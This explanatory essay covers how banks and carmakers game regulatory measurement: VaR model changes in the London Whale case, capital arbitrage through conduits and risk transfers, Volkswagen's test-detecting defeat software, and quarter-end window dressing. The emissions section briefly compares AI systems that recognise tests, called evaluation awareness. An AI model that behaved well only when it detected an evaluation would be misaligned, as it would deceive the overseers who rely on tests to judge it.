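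The largest of these effects, the 50%, is the least certain. Almost no bank changed the length of its price history during the period, so the estimate compares different banks and may partly reflect other differences between them. The estimate for Monte Carlo simulation is only weakly significant after allowing for lasting differences between banks. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026, accepted version) also reports that banks with a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it. This makes it harder to argue that they chose simpler models because their portfolios were safer.

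Larger changes to a model need a supervisor's approval. Mariathasan and colleagues counted 252 approved changes, of which roughly 60% reduced capital requirements. Weakly capitalised banks were less likely than others to move to a stricter model but no more likely to move to a looser one. The researchers think supervisors may have rejected some of the weaker banks' requests for looser models. But they could not observe rejected applications, so the weaker banks may not have applied.

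### The London Whale

These studies have to infer what banks intended, but in one case investigators could read the emails and listen to the phone calls. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs how a London trading desk lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 after the bank replaced the model that measured the desk's risk.

The desk belonged to JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of the bank's surplus deposits. It traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In December 2011, JPMorgan told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets (RWA) so that the bank as a whole would need less capital. The office could have sold risky positions, but the traders estimated that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A manager instead proposed to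 cut RWA by $13 billion, with $7 billion from changes to risk models and $2 billion from a smaller portfolio.

Patrick Hagan, the office's chief quantitative analyst, had already begun designing models to lower its RWA. He adapted one into a new VaR model for the office, although he had never built a VaR model before. The bank used the new model, set at the 95% confidence level, for internal limits and public reports, so it did not itself determine the bank's capital requirement. But the internal limit restricted how much the traders could buy.

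JPMorgan had some reason to think the old model too cautious. Losses should exceed a 95% VaR on 12 or 13 days a year, and Hagan told the Subcommittee that the bank had had no such days in the previous year. That record might have justified a new model, but the bank approved it in a hurry while the office was over its limit.

In mid-January 2012, the office's purchases pushed the whole bank's VaR above its limit of $125 million for four days. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved a temporary limit of $140 million while the office waited for its new model. The bank's reviewers approved the model on 30 January, before its developers had fixed the problems the reviewers had found. The office's VaR for 27 January, the first day the new model covered, was $66 million, when it would have been $132 million under the old model.

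The halving was partly an accident. Hagan said he had not expected such a large drop. He had to copy trading data into spreadsheets by hand, and the bank later found a calculation error that had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. The office had wanted a lower number, and nobody at the bank challenged the result when it came out even lower. The bank also left the office's VaR limit at $95 million, which gave the traders room to buy more. By the end of March, they had increased the face value of their derivatives from $51 billion to $157 billion.

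A separate model, which estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year of severe market stress, gave a clear warning in early March, when it put the possible loss at $6.3 billion. The office's chief market risk officer replied that the numbers looked like "garbage". The estimate was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, because the model estimated an extreme loss rather than the most likely one. But the estimate had risen for a good reason. The traders had added $33 billion of positions, as the bank's head of modelling explained at the time.

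Later that month, Hagan suggested dividing the positions between two capital models to get the lowest total requirement. He described the capital calculation as "an immensely arbitrary and complicated formula" and did not regard the plan as regulatory arbitrage. A colleague advised him not to put such things in email. The bank nevertheless let him choose the initial split to minimise risk-weighted assets, but each position then had to stay under the model he had assigned it to.

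Backtesting requires accurate figures for both VaR and losses, and the traders were also misreporting their losses. On 23 March, the head trader estimated that the portfolio had lost between $300 million and $600 million, depending on which market prices he used. The desk reported a loss of $12 million for the day, far too small to count as an exception.

### What the supervisor knew

JPMorgan's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), received much of the evidence in real time. Between January and April, the investment office breached its risk limits and loss warnings more than 330 times. In routine emails, the bank told the OCC about breaches of every type of limit and about the new VaR model, which would probably reduce the office's VaR by 44%. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no sign that examiners asked about any of it at the time.

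The OCC later said it had considered the desk a low-risk operation that protected the bank against losses on its loans. JPMorgan had encouraged this view. In late January, it told the OCC that it planned to shrink the portfolio. It then left important figures on the investment office out of its regular reports, and the examiners did not notice the omission.

The trades became public because they were large enough to disturb the market. On 6 April, Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a trader nicknamed the London Whale. The OCC was surprised by the news and asked the bank for an explanation. It accepted the bank's reassurances and considered the matter closed by the end of the month. On 10 May, JPMorgan announced losses of $2 billion and withdrew the new VaR model. The losses passed $6 billion by the end of the year.

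The OCC examined the bank's VaR models closely only after this. Senator Carl Levin, who had led the investigation, told regulators in a 2013 letter from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the OCC had found JPMorgan using 40 VaR models that its own reviewers had rejected. He asked regulators to give banks less discretion over their models, and pointed out that the investment office's VaR had halved, doubled and then fallen by about 20% within a year, each time because the bank had changed the model.

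### The multiplier in 2025

The Basel Committee has since moved towards setting capital by expected shortfall, which averages the losses on the very worst days. Regulators still use VaR exceptions to check banks' models, and exceptions can still raise a bank's multiplier. In 2025, the Federal Reserve raised JPMorgan's multiplier to 3.5 after a third successive cluster of exceptions, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. The bank had lost $188 million over two days with exceptions in the second quarter. For the same VaR, a multiplier of 3.5 requires a sixth more capital than the minimum of 3.

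People familiar with the bank told Global Trading that the increase followed automatically from the number of exceptions and was not a judgement on its conduct. Bankers blamed volatile markets after President Trump announced new tariffs in April. This is plausible because a model that relies on past prices will underestimate risk when markets suddenly become more turbulent. Goldman Sachs also had two exceptions that quarter and Morgan Stanley had one, as one would expect from a common cause.

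JPMorgan might need more capital even if the bankers are right, since its VaR was too low for the markets it was trading in. But the multiplier is the same whether the market surprised a bank or the bank deliberately underestimated its risk. Begley and colleagues could allow for turbulent markets by comparing banks within the same quarter, whereas the Basel schedule is based only on each bank's own exceptions.

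## Moving business to where the rules ask for less

A bank can also reduce its capital requirement through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving business to a category with a lighter rule. Everything it reports is then true, so checking the figures won't help a supervisor. The supervisor has to find out whether the risk changed when the business moved.

Under Basel I, a bank needed €8 of capital to hold €100 of company loans, but it could reduce this requirement in several ways. Promises to lend for up to a year required no capital, so banks sold 364-day credit lines and then renewed them. A bank could also move loans to a separate company off its balance sheet. If another bank guaranteed the loans, the lender could use the 20% risk weight for banks and hold €1.60 of capital. Or it could lend through a subsidiary that had a different kind of licence and a different regulator.

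### Conduits before 2007

Moving assets off the balance sheet reduces a bank's risk only if the bank no longer has to cover losses on them. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied a large market in which banks still had to cover the losses on assets they had moved.

A conduit was a company that a bank sponsored to hold mortgages, company loans and other assets that took three to five years to repay. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a form of debt that usually matured within 30 days, and repaid old paper by selling new paper. The buyers were mainly money market funds, whose investments are meant to be almost as safe as cash. Conduits had $1.3 trillion of this paper outstanding in July 2007, twice as much as in January 2004.

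Investors accepted low interest because the sponsoring bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay no matter what happened to the assets, so regulators required as much capital as if it had kept them. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. American regulators saw this as protection against a temporary shortage of buyers and at first required no capital for it.

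Banks then wrote liquidity guarantees that covered credit losses in practice. Many of these guarantees defined default as a downgrade below investment grade. Most of the assets had very high ratings, which agencies usually lowered in stages, and the typical commercial paper matured in less than a month. Investors who heard bad news could therefore collect their money from the bank before the assets met the definition of default.

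In July 2004, American regulators set the capital charge for liquidity guarantees at a tenth of the charge for assets on the balance sheet. Using Acharya and colleagues' rough figures for fees and the cost of capital, a bank with $1 billion of assets faced this choice:

| | Full capital charge | Liquidity guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Capital required | $80 million | $8 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $4 million | $0.4 million |
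| Yearly fees | $1 million | $1 million |
| Yearly result | $3 million loss | $0.6 million profit |

The business was worth doing only at the lower charge. This is strong evidence of motive, although the fee figure comes from just two banks.

Differences between countries and between banks also suggest that banks used conduits to reduce the capital they had to hold. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Elsewhere, banks with less equity relative to total assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees, but not more with credit guarantees, which saved no capital. The kind of guarantee should not have mattered if banks had simply wanted another way to invest.

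On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Investors began refusing to buy new commercial paper, and the amount outstanding fell to $833 billion by December. The sponsors had to honour their guarantees. Acharya and colleagues found that holders of 97.5% of the paper were repaid in full, including all holders of paper with a liquidity guarantee. If the conduits' assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, the sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors lost $2 billion to $5 billion. These loss rates are assumptions, but given the repayment record, the sponsors almost certainly bore most of the losses.

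The 30 largest sponsors would have needed another $68.9 billion of capital to hold the assets themselves. This was only 6% of the capital they had, but some sponsors were far more exposed. The German bank Sachsen Landesbank had $1.3 billion of capital and had guaranteed $12.5 billion of paper, so a loss of little more than 10% on that paper would have wiped out its capital. It needed a rescue eight days after the run began.

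### Securities designed around a rating model

The banks' guarantees also gave conduit paper the top credit rating, which it needed before money market funds could buy it. Firms can aim for a rating as they can for other categories, and before the crisis the rating agencies let the designers of securities see and use the agencies' models.

Designers divided a pool of mortgages into slices, or tranches. The senior tranche lost money only after the junior tranches had been wiped out. Because the senior tranche was the cheapest to finance, designers wanted it as large as possible. They made the junior tranches just thick enough for the senior one to be rated AAA under the model, which left no margin for an error in the model.

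Suppose each borrower in a large pool has a 5% chance of defaulting and lenders lose half of every defaulted loan. An agency rates the senior tranche AAA if its model estimates that the chance of any loss to that tranche is at most 1 in 1,000. If the model assumes a correlation of 5% between borrowers, the formula behind the Basel risk weights implies that junior tranches worth 8.2% of the pool are enough. If the true correlation is 20%, they need to be worth 19.2%. With only 8.2%, the chance that losses reach the senior tranche is 4.3%, more than 40 times the 1 in 1,000 limit.

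Designers could also exploit the inputs. Michael Lewis reports in *The Big Short* (2010) that the agencies looked at the average credit score of a pool's borrowers and wanted it to be around 615. A pool split evenly between scores of 550 and 680 met that standard, although it was far more likely to suffer heavy losses than a pool where everyone scored 615.

The agencies shared responsibility with the issuers who designed the deals. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which repackaged other debt, often mortgage securities. They found that a leading agency frequently approved larger AAA tranches than its main model supported. Before April 2007, 91% of the AAA-rated deals met only the agency's own standard for AA. The issuers paid for the ratings, so the agency had a reason to be generous.

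According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report (2011), Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. That figure doesn't show how much of the failure came from designing securities to fit the rating model, because a nationwide fall in house prices would have led to many downgrades anyway. Griffin and Tang's results are better evidence, since the deals with the most generous adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

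### AIG and the choice of regulator

European banks could reduce their capital requirements by buying protection from the American insurer AIG. Its Financial Products unit sold credit default swaps, under which the seller compensates the buyer if borrowers default. AIG's annual report for 2007 shows $379 billion of swaps sold to provide capital relief to banks, mainly in Europe. They covered about $230 billion of company loans and $149 billion of mortgages.

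AIG sold such swaps through a French bank it owned, so buyers could apply the 20% risk weight for banks. At Basel I weights, this would have reduced their required capital by about $18 billion. The banks kept the loans but now relied on AIG to pay for severe losses.

AIG had also gained some choice over its supervisor. In the late 1990s it set up a small savings bank, which brought the parent company under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), an agency that specialised in savings banks and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. In 2009, Scott Polakoff of the OTS told Congress that his agency should have acted earlier to stop AIG selling the swaps. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the same supervisor in March 2007 by exchanging its national bank charter for a savings bank charter. An agency that depends on fees has a reason not to drive such firms away. However, a savings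 bank charter has ordinary commercial uses, so neither move proves that the firm wanted weak supervision.

The collateral demands that brought AIG down in 2008 came mainly from swaps on about $78 billion of securities, largely backed by mortgages. The swaps it sold for capital relief were a larger set and did not cause its collapse, but they too depended on AIG's ability to pay. If the US government had not lent AIG $85 billion that September, the European banks could have lost their protection, and the capital relief that went with it, in the middle of the crisis.

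### Synthetic risk transfers

Banks now make a similar trade with more safeguards. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps a pool of loans and pays an investor, often a credit fund, to bear part of the losses. The investor usually hands over cash or safe securities at the start, which AIG did not do.

The Basel Committee's *Synthetic risk transfers* (2026) gives the example of a €2 billion pool of loans with a risk weight of 55%, for which a bank needs €88 million of capital. The bank buys protection on the middle tranche.

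| Share of losses | Amount | Who bears them | Bank's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1% | €20 million | Bank | €20.0 million |
| Next 8% | €160 million | Investor | None |
| Remaining 91% | €1,820 million | Bank | €21.8 million |

The requirement falls to €41.8 million. The bank has given up €46.2 million of capital, which could absorb losses anywhere in the bank, and gained €160 million of investors' money, which can absorb losses only in this pool and only until the contract ends.

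*The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* (2026), an article in the *BIS Quarterly Review*, estimates that these deals protected almost €800 billion of loans at the end of 2024. They raised the average issuing bank's main capital ratio by about 0.43 percentage points, against typical ratios of 14 to 16%. The article describes the current risks as modest. However, the Basel Committee found that a few European banks relied on the deals much more heavily and had protected more than a third of their company loans.

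Banks choose which loans' risk to transfer partly by how much capital the loans require. Osberghaus and Schepens (2026), in *Synthetic, but how much risk transfer?*, studied 351 deals by 94 euro area banks. To measure the effect of capital requirements, they used an EU rule that lowers them for loans to firms with yearly revenue of up to €50 million. When a firm passes that limit, the risk weight on its loans rises by about 15 percentage points, although the firm is hardly any riskier. An increase of that size made banks up to 70% more likely to transfer a loan's risk.

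After transferring a loan in one of these deals, a bank also updated its estimate of the borrower's probability of default 12 to 25% less often than other banks lending to the same firm. If it transferred its whole exposure to the firm, the reduction was up to 70%. Osberghaus and Schepens interpret this as weaker monitoring, having found that banks which updated more often were better at predicting defaults. If weaker monitoring leads to more defaults, investors lose money, and the bank may too, because it still bears the first and last losses in many deals.

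Some of the risk may return to banks through loans to the investors. In the Basel Committee's example, an investor buys a $100 note with $40 of its own money and $60 borrowed from a second bank. The note pays 5 percentage points above the risk-free rate and the loan costs 3 points above it, so the investor earns 8 points above the risk-free rate on its $40. But once the note has lost 40% of its value, any further loss can fall on the lending bank.

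Supervisors began to object to such lending in 2025. In February, the European Central Bank warned that it could leave hidden risks in the banking system with less capital behind them. In April, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority told banks that some were treating these notes imprudently when calculating their capital. The Authority had linked bank financing to roughly 10% of the world market. Osberghaus and Schepens estimate that bank credit may supply about a quarter of the money that investors put into euro area deals, but their sample is small and they assume that any rise in investors' borrowing before a deal was entirely for that deal.

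In the IMF working paper *Recycling Risk*, Cortes, Fernandez Dionis and colleagues (2025) also found that tighter rules and the market's small size had contained the danger so far. They warned that investors seeking higher returns might borrow more and accept weaker loans. Supervisors can refuse capital relief when a deal transfers too little risk, and the ECB expects three months' notice of each deal. No severe wave of loan losses has yet tested these safeguards.

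### Lending to private credit funds

A bank can also finance another lender instead of lending to companies itself. Private credit funds raise money from investors and lend it directly to companies, often medium-sized ones that might once have borrowed from a bank. Bank capital rules do not apply to these funds, so the growth of private credit looks like a simple case of business escaping regulation.

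*Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2024) found evidence against the idea that private credit funds were attracted by the chance to operate with less capital than a bank. Under the rules for banks, the median fund would have a capital ratio of 36%, several times what a bank needs.

The arbitrage explanation fits the banks' side of the trade better. Chernenko and colleagues argue that banks prefer lending to the funds partly because these loans, which are backed by collateral worth more than the loan, get relatively favourable capital treatment. Suppose a fund lends companies €100, of which €60 comes from a bank. If the bank's loan qualifies for a 20% risk weight, the bank needs €0.96 of capital. It would need €8 if it lent the companies the full €100 itself at a 100% weight. Much of the saving is justified, because the fund's investors would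 lose €40 before the bank lost anything. Loans to funds are also larger, which makes them cheaper to arrange and manage.

These links are growing, and outsiders can see only part of them. A Federal Reserve Bank of Boston report found that bank lending to private credit had grown for a decade, but that information about the market was limited (Volkova, 2026, *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*). European banks disclosed €120 billion of exposure in early 2026 (Walker, 2026, *European banks disclose €120bn of private credit exposure*), but gaps in their reporting made comparison difficult. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, notes that a prolonged downturn has yet to test private credit.

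Volkova (September 2026) reported in *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* that proposed American cuts to the minimum risk weights on certain securitisations could make it more attractive for banks to finance private credit.

### When arbitrage corrects a bad rule

Arbitrage can be useful when a rule is too strict for a safe activity. If a bank must hold more capital against a loan than the risk justifies, it may refuse the loan or charge the borrower more. Passing the risk to a pension fund lets the lending continue, and the fund may be better placed to bear a loss because its investors cannot all withdraw their money at once.

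Banks correct only the errors that cost them money. Osberghaus and Schepens illustrate this with a bank that has €10 of capital and two equally risky loans of €100, with risk weights of 40% and 60%. Its capital ratio is 10%. If the right weight for both loans is 50%, the first weight is too low and the second too high, so the errors cancel out. The bank then transfers all the risk of the second loan and uses the freed capital to lend another €150 at a 40% weight. Its capital ratio is still 10%, but €10 of capital now supports €250 of risk instead of €200.

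In their data, too, banks lent more after a transfer. The banks' risk-weighted capital ratios stayed the same, but their capital fell relative to total assets. This suggests that even a genuine transfer can leave a bank with less protection against the risks it keeps. The extra lending may still benefit the economy, so a supervisor would have to weigh that benefit against the weaker protection.

The clearest evidence of a harmful deal is that the bank pays when the assets fail, as the conduit sponsors did. To identify such deals beforehand, supervisors can check the contracts for promises to repay investors and ask whether the deal would still make sense if it saved no capital. The conduits would have failed both tests. Some synthetic risk transfers pass the second, since the Basel Committee reports that banks have issued some mainly for reasons other than capital relief.

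The BIS article found that banks with lower capital ratios were somewhat more likely to issue synthetic risk transfers, but a low ratio is a less useful sign of gaming because these banks also have the best reason to shed risk honestly. The investor's ability to pay without borrowing from other banks matters more, but supervisors have little data on it. As of early 2026, the United States and Canada had no specific reporting requirements for these deals, although Canada's supervisor had proposed some in November 2025.

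## Behaving differently when the test is running

A regulator that distrusts a firm's figures can measure what the firm does, but usually only in a sample, such as one car in a laboratory, the air on one day in six, or a bank's balance sheet on the last day of the quarter. The sample is informative only if the firm behaves in much the same way the rest of the time. A firm that knows when the regulator is measuring can behave well only at those times, and the regulator will then get an accurate reading that misleads it about the firm's usual behavior.

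Suppose half of all car models are clean and half are dirty. Clean models pass an emissions test 95% of the time, and dirty models that cannot recognise the test pass 10% of the time. About 90% of the models that pass are then clean. If the dirty models recognise the test 80% of the time, and then pass as often as clean ones, only 55% of the models that pass are clean. If they always recognise it, 50% are clean, the same share as before testing. Repeating the test would not help, because a car that recognised it once will do so again. AI systems that can recognise tests pose the same problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

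### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Regulators usually test a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a prescribed speed for every second of the test. The main US city cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km at an average of 34 km/h. As Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It*, the procedure is standardised and public so that any laboratory can repeat it and every manufacturer faces the same test. But publication also means that carmakers' engineers know exactly what a test looks like. The Federal Reserve has faced a similar choice over whether to publish the models in its bank stress tests.

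In US law, a defeat device is a component or program that weakens a car's emission controls in conditions that drivers can be expected to meet, with exceptions such as protecting the engine. The device needs a signal that no test is under way, and a simple one is enough. In the early 1990s, laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off. General Motors programmed some Cadillacs to burn a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which cured a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

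Volkswagen's software also identified tests by elimination. Contag and colleagues reconstructed how it worked from the engine software and technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online. When the engine started, a switch called the "acoustic condition" went into test mode if temperatures and air pressure were within broad limits, which they nearly always were. The software then checked for signs that the car was on the road.

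From 2007, the software detected tests mainly by the distance covered since the start of the drive. For each of several official test cycles, it stored upper and lower limits on how far a car should have travelled after a given time. A car that covers 18 km in its first ten minutes, for example, cannot be on the US city cycle. Once the car went outside a cycle's limits, the software ruled that cycle out for the rest of the drive. When it had ruled out every cycle, it switched the engine to road mode. Later versions checked up to seven sets of limits.

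Wide limits were the safer choice for Volkswagen. If the software misclassified a test as a road trip, the car could fail certification, whereas the opposite error only made the car run cleanly for longer than Volkswagen wanted.

In road mode, the engine could recirculate less exhaust gas, which produced more nitrogen oxides but less soot. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the resulting nitrogen oxide emissions at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen had a practical reason to avoid the clean mode. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, cited by Contag and colleagues, the soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles of normal use in that mode, when the rules required 120,000.

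Even occasional switches into test mode during ordinary driving seem to have damaged Volkswagen's cars. According to DieselNet's summary of the US criminal charges, engineers in 2012 blamed hardware failures on cars spending too much time in test mode. In 2014, they added a check on the steering wheel, which a driver on rollers has little reason to turn. Contag and colleagues found this check in software from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating. The charges suggest that Volkswagen made the change partly to stop its exhaust parts from wearing out, though the timing also makes it look like an attempt to hide from the investigators.

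### Three cars on Californian roads

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars sold in the United States. The university had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment on three cars and drove them over five routes in California, covering cities, highways and hills. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested two of the cars in its laboratory on the official city cycle.

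| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, as a multiple of the US standard | Nitrogen oxides in CARB's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 | 0.022 g/km, about half the standard |
| B | 5 to 20 | 0.016 g/km, about a third of the standard |
| C | At or below 1, but about 10 on hilly roads | Not tested |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that cars A and B were Volkswagens. It took both the road and laboratory results to show that something was wrong with the test. A car that passes in the laboratory may be clean, and high emissions on the road may come from a fault or a difficult route. But the researchers had found no fault codes, and the same two cars had passed comfortably in the laboratory. The road tests also began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, since diesel cars usually emit most nitrogen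 oxides just after a cold start.

Hills, traffic and the driver still affected the readings. Car B met the standard on flat highway with the cruise control on. Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusion about intent and warned against generalising from three cars. That caution was reasonable, since car C's emissions were also ten times the standard on hills.

### A year of explanations

According to EPA's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, Volkswagen told EPA and CARB for about a year that the high emissions came from various technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it began a voluntary recall to fix the problem. CARB tested repaired cars and found only a limited improvement. It then varied the tests to look for the cause, and none of Volkswagen's technical explanations accounted for the results.

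These explanations were hard to refute one at a time, because Volkswagen knew its software and the regulators could see only the exhaust emissions. The regulators made progress by putting the burden of explanation on the company, refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale until it could account for the emissions. On 3 September 2015, according to a letter from CARB (2015), Volkswagen admitted to a defeat device in its 2-litre diesel cars from model year 2009 onwards. The admission came 16 months after the May 2014 report, and the cars had been passing the tests for more than five years before that report.

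In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*. The plea settles the question of the company's intent, but German courts are still deciding which individuals were responsible. Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reports that a fifth criminal trial, with six defendants, was under way in Braunschweig in November 2026, more than 11 years after the scandal broke. In October, a court in Celle had overturned Volkswagen's 2021 settlement with Rupert Stadler, the former head of its Audi subsidiary, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026). Under that settlement, Stadler was to pay €4.1 million towards the roughly €300 million in damage attributed to him,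 according to Autohaus' *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*.

### Tests that a car cannot recognise

Regulators responded by making tests less predictable. Within days of its first notice, EPA told all manufacturers that it would add checks designed to find defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. CARB did the same and screened two cars with Volkswagen's larger 3-litre engine. In November 2015, EPA issued a second notice alleging that cars with this engine left their clean mode one second after the first 1,370 seconds of the standard test.

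An unannounced test raises little concern about fairness if the regulator uses it only to decide which cars to investigate and keeps the published cycle as the legal standard. It is harder to defend if a car can fail on it, because the manufacturer can then reasonably object that it didn't know what to design for.

The European Union went further and made road driving part of the approval test. This reform was under way before the Volkswagen scandal. A report by ICCT (2014) on 15 diesel cars and 97 trips mentions an EU working group that was already preparing road tests. New models have had to pass a road test since September 2017. The driver takes the car, fitted with measuring equipment, through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes.

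Road tests needed a looser limit because traffic, weather and driving style vary between trips, even on the same road, and portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory's. The EU at first allowed a car to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later cut this to 1.43 times. Even under the first allowance, a car emitting 15 times the laboratory limit would fail. The rules also set ranges for temperature and altitude, so a manufacturer can still design for the test to some extent by letting emission controls weaken outside those ranges.

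Regulators could also inspect the software. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched engine software for pairs of limits matching official test cycles. The program flagged 406 of 926 versions as containing a potential defeat device, and it worked at least 100 times faster than laboratory tests could have. But it could find only devices built like Volkswagen's. The researchers had to discover by hand that a Fiat 500X cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars detected laboratory tests.

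Regulators can also require manufacturers to disclose such functions. According to ICCT (2016), US rules already made carmakers list every auxiliary emission control, with a justification and the quantities it sensed. Volkswagen broke that rule for years, so the requirement did not prevent the fraud. But once investigators found the function, its absence from the list was itself a violation.

### When different behaviour is allowed

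After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, by a factor of more than six on average, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Most of these manufacturers did not deny that their emission controls weakened in ordinary use, but argued that the exemptions, such as the one for protecting the engine, allowed it.

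A court then has to decide whether the car's behaviour or the reason for it matters. Suppose a car reduces its emission controls below 15°C, and laboratories test at 20 to 30°C. The car can pass in the laboratory and pollute for much of a European winter without recognising that it is being tested. A rule based on effects treats this design as suspect unless the manufacturer can justify it, while a rule based on purpose requires the claimant to show that the manufacturer designed the feature with the test in mind.

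The English High Court took a view closer to the second in July 2026. After a trial about 20 sample vehicles, it ruled largely in favour of Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and the Stellantis brands Peugeot and Citroën. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the judge held that a defeat device must have the "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of changing the controls when it detects the test cycle. Lawyers for the claimants, of whom there are about 1.6 million across the wider litigation, said that courts elsewhere in Europe had read the law more broadly and that they were considering an appeal. On the High Court's reading, a large gap between laboratory and road emissions is not enough to prove a violation, so road tests are less useful as evidence in court than as a condition for approving new cars.

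### Air monitors that run one day in six

A firm can recognise a test without software if the regulator publishes the date. Under the US Clean Air Act, areas that exceed limits on airborne particles face costly restrictions. Many particle monitors run only every sixth day, because someone has to collect a filter and weigh it in a laboratory. The EPA publishes the monitoring schedule in advance.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these monitors on days when they were on and off. A six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often and the weather does not follow it, so the air should be equally clean on both kinds of day if nobody responds to the monitoring schedule. Particle pollution was about 1.6% higher on the unmonitored days. The gap was larger when pollution was high and an area was at greater risk of breaking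 the limit, and it disappeared after monitors closed.

An average gap of 1.6% is far smaller than a factor of 35, but it is hard to explain innocently because almost nothing except the monitoring schedule repeats every six days. Satellites cannot show who cut their emissions, but Zou found that local governments issued more air quality warnings on monitored days. This suggests that officials helped to coordinate the reductions. They had a reason to, since a violation would burden the whole area.

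Choosing the monitoring days at random would in principle be the cheapest remedy. However, state and local agencies operate the monitors, so the people who prepare the filters would still know the dates, and they work for governments that want the area to pass. A monitor that runs all the time leaves no unmonitored days to anticipate, but it costs more to buy and may need careful calibration to match the filter method. Regulators could also use satellite data to choose where to install continuous monitors.

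### Balance sheets on the reporting date

Banks can anticipate a measurement even more easily, because many rules apply to their balance sheets as they stand on the last day of a quarter or year. Shrinking the balance sheet for that date is called window dressing. The simplest way is to cut back repo, in which one party lends cash, often overnight, and takes securities as collateral. A bank can let these loans expire just before the reporting date and make new ones a few days later.

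Suppose a bank has €40 billion of capital and €1,000 billion of exposures, so its leverage ratio is 4%. It sheds €100 billion of repo for the last five of the quarter's 63 trading days.

| What the rule measures | Exposures | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Last day of the quarter | €900 billion | 4.44% |
| Average of three month-ends | €967 billion | 4.14% |
| Average of every trading day | €992 billion | 4.03% |

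A bank can still report 4.44% under a month-end average by shedding the repo at the end of every month. With a daily average, it can report that ratio only by staying smaller for the whole quarter, which is what the rule is meant to achieve.

In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Market* (2015), Benjamin Munyan estimated that banks from outside the United States withdrew an average of $170 billion, or about a tenth of the total, from one large part of the US repo market at each quarter-end. Many of these banks reported their leverage as of the quarter-end, whereas American banks had to use daily averages. Seasonal demand for cash would have affected both groups, so the difference in reporting rules is a better explanation.

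Year-end reporting creates a similar incentive for the largest banks. The Basel Committee scores each bank's importance to the financial system and requires more capital, in steps, from banks with higher scores. A bank with a score of 335 needs extra capital equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets (RWA), but with a score of 325 it needs only 1.5%. If the bank has €500 billion of RWA, reducing its score by ten points on one day can save it €2.5 billion of capital for a year. *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) found that at year-end these banks cut back on the activities that raise their scores, and cut back more when they had more to gain.

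The Basel Committee called window dressing unacceptable in 2018, partly because it disrupts the markets that the banks withdraw from. In 2019, it decided that banks should disclose a leverage ratio based on daily averages of repo and similar transactions, alongside the quarter-end figure. In March 2024, it proposed scoring the largest banks on averages over the year instead of year-end values.

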